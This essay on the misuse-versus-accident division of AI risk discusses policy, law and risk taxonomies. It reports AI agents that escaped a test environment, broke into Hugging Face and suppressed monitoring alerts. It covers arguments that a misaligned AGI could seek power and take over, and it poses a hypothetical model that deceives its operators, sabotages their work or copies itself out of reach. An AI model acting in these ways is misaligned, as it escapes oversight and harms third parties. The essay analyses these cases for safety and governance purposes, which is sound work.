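A defender of the division can reply that all of this concerns unusual events, most of them in tests. Nobody needs a table of intentions to see that a fraudster who clones a voice to steal money is misusing AI, or that a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine has made an error. Anthropic (2026) described further cases of people abusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main worry, that AI lets attackers work faster and on more targets, is about ordinary misuse on a larger scale.

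Some figures support the reply that hard cases are rare. After its first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training. It found nothing else as serious as the four hacking incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. But most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to attack anyone. Only 9.2 million showed signs of internet access that called for a second look. In AISI's test, where Mythos 5 had a hard hacking task and an open connection, it took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. Hard cases are therefore rare overall but common in some settings, and people are giving agents more access to real systems.

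Harms that are neither clearly misuse nor clearly accident may be common. The AI Risk Repository, an MIT database, sorts risks that other researchers have described. In its first version, from 2024, Slattery and colleagues classified 777 risks, 35% as intentional and 37% as unintentional. For most of the remaining 28%, the descriptions did not make the intent clear. Many of these may be unclear only because the descriptions were vague. The percentages also reflect how often researchers describe a risk rather than how often the harm occurs, so a widely discussed risk that has never happened can count for more than a fraud that happens every day.

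Counting real incidents would be a fairer test. The same MIT project uses a language model to sort entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports of harm, by whether the harm was intentional and whether a person or an AI system caused it. Such counts depend on what journalists choose to cover, and a fake video of a politician is more likely to make the news than faulty code. They also depend on early reports of motive, which are often wrong. Anthropic took six weeks to change its explanation from operational failure to misalignment, and the first accounts of the Hugging Face break-in described the agents as stealing answers, though the agents no longer needed them.

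METR has already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. It has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" led to a model's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. A database of the answers could at least show how often an agent's apparent aims differed from those of the people responsible for it.

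## Do safeguards against one kind of risk make the other worse?

OpenAI's agents would probably not have broken into Hugging Face if they had followed the company's wishes more faithfully. But a more faithful agent would also have been more useful to the hackers who used Claude for spying, because they had to check its work for invented results. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that this problem is general, because many techniques that stop an AI from acting against its operators' wishes also give more power to operators whose wishes are dangerous.

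### Two routes to catastrophe

The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define as AI better than people at virtually every kind of thinking. They assume such a system would pursue goals and could dominate humanity if it tried.

Suppose first that the system is misaligned. Whatever its goals are, it could probably achieve them better with more power. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to grow wheat could both use more money and computers, and neither could continue if someone switched it off. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. If it is right, a misaligned AGI would have a reason to take control away from people, and by assumption it would be able to.

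Suppose engineers make the system do exactly what its operators want. It would then have no reason of its own to seize power, but its operators might. A small group with the only AGI could use it to manipulate a population or covertly take over a country. If many people had access, any of them could try. Anyone who tried would need the system to be at least partly aligned with them, because a plan with many steps will fail if the system starts to pursue something else halfway through.

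Anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity should also believe that a person in control of an aligned AGI could do so, because the two systems would have the same abilities.

### Objections about power-seeking

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that extreme power may be no more useful for most goals than a moderate amount. Seeking it also takes resources, and a system might do better by working on its goal directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior system could take control using few resources. They also expect companies to build systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, for which more power is always useful. Such a system could work on its goal directly and seek power as well.

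Another objection is that an AGI may not pursue any single goal consistently. Training might instead give it habits for different situations, like those that make up much of human behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system with such habits could still learn to plan, because planning is useful for so many tasks. The habits themselves could also include seeking power, since training keeps whatever habits work.

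These replies make a takeover by a misaligned AGI plausible without showing that it is likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that the instrumental convergence thesis needs much more evidence. They also concede that misaligned systems might pose less danger of a takeover if their goals are limited or inconsistent.

### Why it is a trade-off and not a dilemma

The philosopher Simon Friederich has argued that the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment, because a fully aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. If that were true, every step towards alignment would reduce the risk of accidents but increase the risk of misuse.

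Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung deny that alignment leads to misuse by definition, because the definition of alignment leaves open whose wishes count. A system aligned with one company's managers might harm everyone else for the managers' benefit, but one aligned with the interests of everyone who could be harmed would leave no one out. Nobody knows how to build the second kind of system, but the argument only requires that it be possible.

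Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but too poorly aligned to carry out a dictator's long, complicated plan. Another could be obedient enough to help with one terrible attack and still be likely to act against its operators later.

A system with dynamic alignment adopts its operators' new goals when their goals change, so it is useful to anyone who takes control of it. A system with static alignment keeps its original goals, which makes it harder to misuse, but it gradually becomes misaligned as its operators' goals change.

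The size of the trade-off depends on the technique and on who can use it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over ten years is 4% from misalignment and 2% from misuse (these numbers are invented). A new training technique lowers the first to 1% and raises the second to 3%. The total falls from about 6% to about 4%, so the technique is worth using. If criminals can also get the model and apply the technique for their own ends, the risk from misuse might rise to 6% instead of 3%, and the total would be about 7%.

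### Which alignment techniques help misusers?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that several common techniques probably do increase the risk of misuse.

The most widely used safeguard is training on feedback, in which people or another AI model compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Companies use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless. A more helpful and honest model is a better assistant to a terrorist as well as to a student. Training for harmlessness counters this, but users have often found prompts that get around it, and research from 2024 showed that a small amount of further training can undo it. "Constitutional AI", the 2022 Anthropic paper that introduced a version using written principles and AI feedback, acknowledged that the method would make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

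Representation engineering works on the model's internal activity. Researchers find the pattern that corresponds to honesty, for example, and strengthen it while the model runs. They can weaken it just as easily to make the model lie. This requires access to the model's internals, so an ordinary customer cannot do it, but the developer or a thief who has stolen the weights can.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about research on robustness, a model's ability to behave reliably on unusual or hostile inputs. A robust model is harder to trick, and the research does not give anyone a new way to choose a model's goals. But if developers chose those goals badly, robustness could make them harder to correct.

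The risk of misuse also depends on how independently an AI acts. A passive tool cannot refuse anyone, but a highly capable agent that wanted to resist misuse would probably succeed. Today's agents are far from being able to do this, and giving a model more to read and more tools to use also gives attackers more ways to manipulate it, for example by hiding instructions in emails.

The main weakness of this assessment is that it doesn't estimate how much any technique adds to misuse. Almost nobody could misuse a model that ignored instructions, but companies would train their models to follow instructions even if they cared nothing about safety, because customers pay for it. Alignment research might therefore add little misuse. The two risks can also fall together. In OpenAI's tests, Astra did better than its predecessor on both. But Astra is also much better at hacking, so each remaining failure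 could do more damage.

### Should a model obey a harmful order?

Suppose an interior ministry has licensed an AI model, and an official fully authorized to use it tells it to search phone records for everyone who has spoken to a certain journalist. If the model always obeys, it will help silence the journalist's sources. If it instead applies its own standards for which orders are acceptable, it may refuse when the official is investigating a real crime, and those standards may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed.

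Besides obeying, the model could openly refuse and do nothing else, or it could act against the ministry by pretending to search while deleting the records, or by copying itself somewhere the ministry cannot reach. An open refusal keeps the model from contributing to the harm and leaves people in control, because they can still switch it off, retrain it or do the work themselves. Sabotage might protect the sources this time, but developers would then have a model that deceives its operators whenever its judgment conflicts with theirs.

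#### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models on 14 September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reported that the draft forbids models from ever resisting correction or shutdown. In *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, Hennis (2026) explains that the code takes priority over the policies of the operator (the organisation that builds a product on the model), which take priority over the user's preferences. Text on a web page or in a file has no authority by default, which is meant to stop attacks like the one on the shop owner's email.

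A model that puts human control first can still refuse some human orders. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, lists red lines that neither operators nor users can override, including bans on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. If a model can finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it must fail the task. The model should therefore refuse a minister's order to carry out a cyberattack.

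The ministry's phone search is a harder case because it is neither a cyberattack nor a weapon of mass destruction. The official's authority would seem to be enough to permit it, unless another part of the code forbids it. In an August 2026 commentary on this kind of danger, GARP, an association of risk managers, gave the example of a dictatorship whose AI identifies dissent and censors speech exactly as the ruler wants. Humans fully control such a system, and it is dangerous because it "obeys too well".

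#### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says Claude need not take part in a project it finds morally abhorrent, even if Anthropic gives the order. One of Anthropic's reasons is that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed the help of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI does their work, that check disappears unless the AI can refuse too.

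Claude may object to correction, but it must not resist by lying, sabotaging the work or trying to escape. The constitution generally gives this kind of safety priority over Claude's other ethical judgements. Anthropic and Microsoft therefore agree about shutdown and differ mainly over refusals.

| Order from an authorised person | Microsoft's draft code | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
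| Help to build a biological weapon | Refuse | Refuse |
| Do something harmful that no specific rule forbids | Probably obey, if it fits the operator's policy | May refuse openly on moral grounds |
| Shut down | Comply | May object, but must not resist |
| Accept retraining | Comply | May object, but must not resist |

Microsoft's approach makes refusals easier to predict and test, which helps companies that rely on the model, but nobody can write a rule for every harmful order. Anthropic's approach can cover orders that nobody foresaw, but it depends on the model's judgement, and Mythos 5 badly misjudged evidence while trying to finish a task. A user can also try to get the model to comply by telling it a false story, as the spies did.

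The best model for the ministry's order is probably one that can refuse but cannot resist. A mistaken refusal usually only delays the search, since the official can ask a person to do it. It does more harm in an emergency, or where no person could do the work quickly enough.

A model that accepts retraining will also accept it from someone who wants to remove its refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make this point about corrigibility, which means letting people correct a system, because anyone who can correct an AI's goals can also give it worse ones. Claude's constitution partly addresses this by telling Claude to stop helping if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, but Claude must still not resist retraining. Laws, courts and staff who can object therefore have to provide most of the protection against a dangerous owner.

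Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. At the time of publication, Microsoft was not yet using its draft in training and planned to use a revised version from 2027. The code also does not apply to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so the ministry could choose one of those.

### Downloadable weights

Publishing a model's weights can reduce accidents, because more people can study the model, and increase misuse, because anyone can remove its safeguards. But it can also make accidents worse and some kinds of misuse less likely.

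#### More people can find and fix faults

In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue for open models, based on a meeting of more than 45 specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. Outsiders with the weights can look inside a model, test it more precisely and build their own safeguards. An organisation that has tested one version can also keep it, whereas a model on a company's servers may change without warning. François and colleagues compare open models to published security tools, which American cybersecurity officials think help defenders more than attackers.

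Most of this is argument rather than measurement, but 2025 research on emergent misalignment provides a good example. One group produced the effect by training models with public weights on bad medical and financial advice. In further work, members of the group found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the misaligned answers. Removing it sharply reduced the misbehaviour, even in models trained on different bad data. OpenAI's staff could do similar work on their own closed models, but outsiders can do it only if they have access to a model's internals.

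#### Anyone can remove the safeguards

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much publishing the weights could help someone misuse the model. Its researchers retrained the model to comply with harmful requests, and it almost entirely stopped refusing. They then trained it to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking. It still did not reach OpenAI's High threshold in either area, so OpenAI released it.

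That result was reassuring about gpt-oss because the model's abilities were limited, so it does not apply to stronger open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which rivals Claude Mythos 5 at hacking. Filtering the training data makes harmful abilities harder to restore than refusals are to remove, but the retraining of Evo 2 showed that restoring them is possible.

#### The effects on accidents and on concentrated power

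Publishing weights can increase accidents because the developer loses the ability to intervene. OpenAI can quickly halt a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a published model if researchers later discover that it sabotages some tasks. Closed models also usually come with filters that check inputs and outputs. François and colleagues note that people who build on open models often have to find and install their own filters, which do not always work together. A small firm that doesn't install them could cause an accident with a model that would have been safer on its developer's servers.

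On the other hand, public weights make it harder for one company or government to be the only one with powerful AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider such concentration a crucial factor in catastrophic misuse. If a ruling party controls the only capable model in a country, its opponents cannot use AI to expose a false video or defend their computers. But public weights help the opponents only if they have enough computing power to run a model, and they also give the ruling party a model that the developer cannot stop it from using.

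Developers can get much of the research benefit without publishing their most dangerous models. Researchers could study emergent misalignment, for example, in a very small model. Some failures probably appear only in very capable agents, and for those a company can give outside researchers access to the model's internals, much as OpenAI has begun to do with its embedded assessments. But the company decides whom to let in and can leave out its harshest critics. A government institute that chose the researchers would reduce this problem, at least in a country whose government people trust.

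### Measures that reduce both risks

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "uniform improvements" for measures that lower one risk without raising the other. They expect to find more of them in laws and institutions than in alignment research. Their examples include independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, and checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. They do not measure the effects, but an independent assessor can look for weak refusals and signs of misalignment in the same assessment, and a company that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it whoever is to blame.

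**Limiting what a model can reach** works against both misuse and accidents because an AI needs access to do damage. If an office assistant has no connection to the payroll system, a dishonest employee cannot use it to steal salaries, and the assistant cannot change salaries by mistake or on its own initiative. Microsoft's draft code includes a similar expectation that models work with the minimum privileges they need. By contrast, limits on who may use AI keep it away from some criminals but also concentrate power in the people who still have access, so strict limits could increase the worst kind of misuse.

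Monitoring can catch a harmful action before anyone knows whether it was misuse or an accident. An alert that an agent is copying a customer database is useful whether a thief planted the instruction or the agent misunderstood its task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider such methods promising but not easy to introduce without other drawbacks. One drawback is that monitoring helps whoever reads the alerts, so a dictator could use the same tools to make sure an AI never refuses an order. Monitoring reduces misuse by the people in charge only if someone outside their control can see the results.

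**Requiring two people to approve important changes** would help with that problem inside a company, much as working in pairs does in the Rotterdam laboratory. If an AI company required two people from different teams to approve any retraining of a deployed model, the second person could notice a faulty dataset, and one malicious employee could not quietly remove the model's refusals. The rule would not help if both people took orders from the same dishonest executive.

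**Stronger defences in society** reduce the damage from any source. A hospital that has fixed a software flaw is protected from both criminals and runaway AI agents that would exploit it, and a DNA supplier that screens every order will stop a dangerous one no matter who places it. Such defences work best against misuse and limited accidents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that these defences would do much against the sudden takeover they imagine, because they assume an AI system powerful enough to overcome such protections. If people gave up control to AI gradually over years, strong institutions would have a better chance of noticing and stopping it.

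### Separate tests, joint decisions

The trade-off is a reason to plan for misuse and misalignment together. A team working only on misalignment might choose the most obedient model, while a team working only on misuse might want one that resists any order it classifies as harmful. Either team could meet its own target and still increase the company's overall risk.

The company still needs separate tests, because a high refusal rate is no evidence that an agent will respect the limits of a task. Some companies already track both risks in one document. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2026, for example, covers help with weapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of control. But listing both risks is only a start, because the trade-off appears when a developer makes a change.

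Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend that papers on alignment techniques include a short assessment of whether the technique could help misusers. They also want safety tests to consider misuse by a model's designers and by people who have stolen it, as well as by ordinary users. A developer could apply the same idea by running tests for both misuse and accident risks before and after every major change in training. If the developer measures refusals only before training the model to follow operators more closely, it will not find out how many refusals that training removed.

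## What does the division leave out, and would another work better?

In March 2018 a self-driving car Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across the road. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision software, which made the crash look like a typical accident. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the woman early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

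Nobody at Uber wanted to hurt a pedestrian, so the crash was an accident. But an official who only classified it that way would probably recommend better software without asking why capable engineers had disconnected a brake, or whether they should have expected someone to die.

### Causes before the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that people who think in terms of misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Those people then propose remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for the culprit.

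Much of the response to the Uber crash followed this pattern. The car's safety driver was looking at a phone instead of the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but did charge the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, also gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. But it found that Uber had assessed its risks badly, supervised its drivers poorly, and failed to design the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. The early commentators had therefore been partly right about the software, though the board published these findings after Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their article.

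Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted policymakers to consider structural risk too. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide. In Uber's case, competition raised the risk, and other companies were under the same pressure.

For example, suppose ten companies are testing self-driving cars, and each takes shortcuts that give it a 5% chance per year of killing someone. The chance of at least one fatal crash in a year is about 40%. If one company eliminates its risk, the chance falls only to 37%, but if a regulator makes all ten halve theirs, it falls to 22%. The careful company may also lose investors to the other nine, which would make it harder to stay careful.

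The woman in Tempe might well have lived if Uber's engineers had left the car's automatic braking on. The company's choice therefore mattered a great deal in that crash, but much less to the chance that some company would eventually kill someone by taking a similar shortcut.

#### When AI changes the incentives

In the Uber case, existing incentives made an AI system more dangerous, but AI can also create dangerous incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country might fear losing them all at once. In a crisis it might then attack first, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The war might not involve any AI weapons, and every AI system might have worked as intended.

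Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw a historical comparison with the railways before the First World War. European armies relied on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a war that few governments wanted. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that the nuclear scenario is uncertain too.

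Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change incentives by imposing the same rules on every company, though regulators often lack the money or expertise. Changing incentives between countries is harder because no higher authority can impose rules on them. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would probably adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. An adversary could reason the same way. Countries have sometimes overcome this kind of problem, as they did with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, an agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

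#### A perspective or a category?

Several later schemes make structural risk a third category beside misuse and accident. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, warns that this can cause confusion and treats structure mainly as a perspective that people can take on any risk. For example, pressure to publish may lead researchers to release a language model that someone else uses to spread false information. This is misuse, but the incentive to publish is also one of its causes.

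If structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural, though one can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk. In a later comment, one of the essay's writers gave a simpler version, saying that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often all three. On this view, sorting cases by which one is "mostly" to blame adds little, because it is unclear what "mostly" means.

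### Does "accident" excuse negligence?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) says he expects developers to deploy dangerous systems negligently, because much of the possible harm would fall on other people. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which in this debate mostly means the risk that AI kills everyone. If negligent deployment leads to a disaster, Krueger thinks calling it an accident absolves the people responsible, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did.

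Krueger thinks "misuse" is just as misleading, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. An engineer who disconnects a brake to save the unit from closure is a small example of this.

He also wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and recommended the *Clarifications* essay as an introduction. But that essay argues against estimating what share of the risk is structural. It would be more consistent with the essay to say that bad incentives are an important cause of most of the ways AI might kill everyone.

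Several researchers replied to Krueger's post that people are blamed for accidents all the time. John Wentworth said he associates the word "accident" with an obvious risk that nobody dealt with, as in many industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper on four areas of risk, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents but blame on Boeing. Shah thought "structural", rather than "accident", suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong.

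Krueger called this a good point but kept his objection. He thought that if people blamed developers alone, they would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

Steven Byrnes added that the official commission on the Three Mile Island accident, a partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant in 1979, assigned plenty of blame. But Olivier Coutu noted that road-safety specialists are moving away from "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Both uses of the word are evidently common, so readers who see a disaster called an accident may not know whether anyone was careless.

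Byrnes and Rob Bensinger also defended the distinction itself. Byrnes wanted a way to distinguish cases where the people who switched on an AI wanted a catastrophe from cases where they did not. In his experience, newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone assume that some villain must want it to happen, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise. Bensinger thought the two concepts were "very natural", whatever people call them.

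Bensinger's example shows that the sorting can still be difficult. In it, someone tries to use an AI to become a dictator but cannot control it, and the AI causes a catastrophe. Bensinger would call this an accident, because the person's plan no longer affects the outcome. Someone who sorts cases by the user's purpose would call it misuse. Bensinger's choice is useful for engineers, since better control of the AI would have prevented this catastrophe. But better control would also have helped the would-be dictator, so a policymaker would want to stop the attempt as well.

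### Arguments about words and arguments about causes

Part of this dispute is only about words. Krueger suggested that "unintentional" would usually be better than "accident", and nobody in the discussion gave a reason against it. A writer could call a harm unintentional and state separately whether anyone was at fault.

Byrnes asked Krueger whether he would still object if a browser extension replaced every "accident" with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who ran the AI did not specifically want. Krueger said he would. The phrase assumes that a catastrophe would come from one program that one group of people decided to run, and he thinks this rules out many of the ways it could happen.

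Byrnes then described such a case. The generals of two countries each tell an advanced AI to win a war, both AIs obey, and everyone dies in the crossfire. This need not involve misuse, and neither AI did anything its designers had not wanted. Byrnes agreed that misuse and accident are therefore not a good dichotomy for existential risk. He still thought that in most cases it would be clear whether an AI was doing what its designers specifically intended or something they never wanted. Krueger doubted even that, because people's intentions leave so much unspecified. For example, the generals intended to win, but surely did not intend to kill their own citizens.

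The remaining disagreement is about causes, and it affects what governments should do. Better engineering and more careful staff might be enough if the main danger is that one developer loses control of one system. But if the main danger is that competition keeps pushing developers to take chances, a careful developer will fall behind and a less careful one will take its place. OpenAI's recent call for common limits on all developers assumes that the danger from competition is at least partly real.

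The two dangers can also occur together, as they did at Uber. A safety engineer with the authority to refuse could have kept the braking system enabled, but a company worried about its competitors had little reason to give anyone that authority.

### Intention, recklessness and negligence

Lawyers have long named the degrees of fault between wanting a harm and being unable to foresee it. A comment below the *Clarifications* essay suggests borrowing these terms for AI. Their definitions vary between countries and between criminal and civil law, but the table illustrates them roughly with the example of a builder who throws old tiles off a roof into the street.

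| Degree of fault | State of mind | The builder |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Wants the harm | Aims a tile at someone |
| Oblique intention | Does not want the harm but knows it is practically certain | Tips a load of tiles onto a crowded pavement to finish early |
| Recklessness | Knows there is a serious risk and takes it anyway | Knows that people often walk past, but throws without looking |
| Negligence | Fails to take the care a reasonable person would take | Never thinks about who might be below |
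| No fault | Could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented the harm | Closes and checks the street, but a child has hidden under a tarpaulin |

In AI policy, misuse normally covers the first row and accident covers at least the last three. The second row is disputed. Krueger wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and courts often treat a harm as intended if someone knew it was practically certain. The larger problem is that "accident" covers both the builder who never thought about the street and the one who closed it, though a court would probably make only the first builder pay for the injury.

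Negligence depends on whether a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen this kind of harm, not on whether the defendant felt careless. This helps with a worry Bensinger raised in the discussion, that a machine-learning researcher who hears about the risk of "recklessness" may think "I don't feel reckless at work" and ignore the warning.

A foreseeable risk is not enough for negligence, since almost everything carries some risk. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, proposed a way to work out how much care someone owes. A person is negligent if

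B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose that leaving Uber's emergency brake on would have cost $100,000 in interrupted tests, and that switching it off added a 2% chance of killing someone. If a court valued a death at $10 million, the expected loss would be $200,000, twice the cost of the precaution, so switching off the brake would be negligent. These numbers are invented, and courts rarely do the calculation so explicitly. If the engineers knew roughly how large the risk was and took it to impress their boss, their conduct would look more like recklessness.

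The formula is harder to use for the disasters that most worry Krueger. Nobody can reliably estimate P, and L is so large that even a tiny P would justify almost any precaution. No court could make a company pay damages after it had killed everyone, so the law would have to address the risk before the harm occurs.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta dismissed talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argued that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

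Bonta's argument is about what OpenAI knew, and he does not allege that the company wanted its agents to attack anyone. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments, which made containing those models more important. Bonta also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.

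Whether OpenAI's staff "ignored" or "missed" the signs matters on the legal scale, but either would be an accident in AI policy. They were arguably reckless if they saw the signs and carried on, and arguably negligent if they failed to notice signs that a reasonable developer would have noticed.

Bonta uses much of the reasoning of a negligence case, but neither of his two legal claims is for negligence. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), one claim relies on a state law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it promised secure test environments and constant monitoring. The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

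These claims may suit the state better than negligence would. A negligence plaintiff normally has to show that they suffered damage, and Hugging Face is the more obvious victim here. OpenAI said the July incident did not affect customer data or the availability of services, while Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. A nuisance claim lets the state focus on the danger that remains. The complaint describes later discoveries of similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

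Some of Bonta's evidence came too late to show what OpenAI could have foreseen before the July attack. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) mentions an OpenAI report from October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. That discovery could still help show that the danger continues.

#### What California wants

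California is asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, as well as restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties. The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, they would total $5 billion. The court orders could matter more than either sum because they could determine how OpenAI tests its next models.

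#### OpenAI's response

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The company also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Bonta accuses it of obstructing his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents. The court has yet to test these allegations.

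Pusateri's point about other labs is a reasonable argument for rules that apply to all labs. A court order against OpenAI would not directly bind its competitors and might give them an advantage. The point is weaker as a defence to a charge of carelessness, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, the attack was easier to foresee.

Following common practice is not a complete defence in American negligence law either. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand decided a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Their crews had missed the weather warnings because the tugs had no working radios. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

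In the lawsuit, Bonta uses OpenAI's own warnings about cyberattacks as evidence that it understood the danger, so another company's lawyers might advise it to publish fewer warnings or investigate less. Biologists face a similar problem, since fear of punishment can discourage staff from reporting laboratory accidents. A legal duty to test models and report the results would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant.

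### Sorting the Uber crash in other ways

Researchers have proposed many other ways to classify AI risks. The Uber crash is a useful test for these alternatives because people know a good deal about its causes, and the accident label covers few of them.

Besides intent, the AI Risk Repository records whether a person or an AI system causes each risk, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. In the first version, Slattery and colleagues attributed 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to people. They placed 65% after deployment and 10% before it, and left the rest unassigned.

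Two careful people could easily disagree about how to record the Uber crash. One might attribute it to the car, which hit the woman, and the other to the people who had disconnected the brake. They could also disagree about whether it happened before or after deployment, since the car was on a public road but Uber was still testing it. They would agree that the harm was unintentional, but the official in Arizona already knew that. The repository is more useful for searching or comparing hundreds of risks, for example to find out whether a proposed law has overlooked the ones that arise before deployment.

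#### Who is accountable?

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, sort risks by accountability. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists their six types: diffusion of responsibility, effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, wilful indifference, weaponisation by criminals and weaponisation by states.

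Wilful indifference comes close to what Krueger found missing. It describes people who do not want to cause harm but care too little about it to stop. The Uber crash belongs in this category if the engineers knew how much danger they were creating, and in "worse than expected" if they underestimated it. An investigator would have to read their messages and test records to find out. The answer would affect the remedy, because underestimating danger calls for better risk assessment, while indifference calls for penalties that give managers a reason to attend to safety.

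Critch and Russell designed their categories for harm to whole societies, so a single road death is too small to fit them. The categories are also hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows what a future developer will expect or care about.

#### What pushed people to take the risk?

Another scheme in Chin's survey divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The Uber crash would fall under both the AI race and organisational risks, so an official could respond with industry-wide rules and better safety management inside each company.

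The overlap is useful in this case because one source of danger can lead to another. A company racing its competitors might spend less on security, and a criminal might then steal its model. An official who recorded this only as malicious use would miss the chance to require better security.

Kyle Kilian's 2024 framework divides structural risk in more detail, into social conditions that make AI more dangerous, AI systems that disrupt society, and harmful feedback loops between the two. Competition at Uber is one of the social conditions. A feedback loop could have followed if Uber's smoother rides had led investors to expect the same from other companies, which then switched off their own automatic braking. There is no evidence that this happened, but officials could guard against it by requiring every company to publish which safety systems it disables during tests, so that investors would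 know why a ride was so smooth.

The weakness of structural analysis is that almost any harm has social causes if an investigator goes back far enough. Tracing the Uber crash to capitalism, for example, would not help an official decide what to do about the next test car. The analysis is useful if it stops at a cause that someone has the power to change.

#### Seven dimensions

Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of choosing one category for it. They fit the Uber crash roughly as follows:

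| Dimension | Question | Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did someone want the harm? | No |
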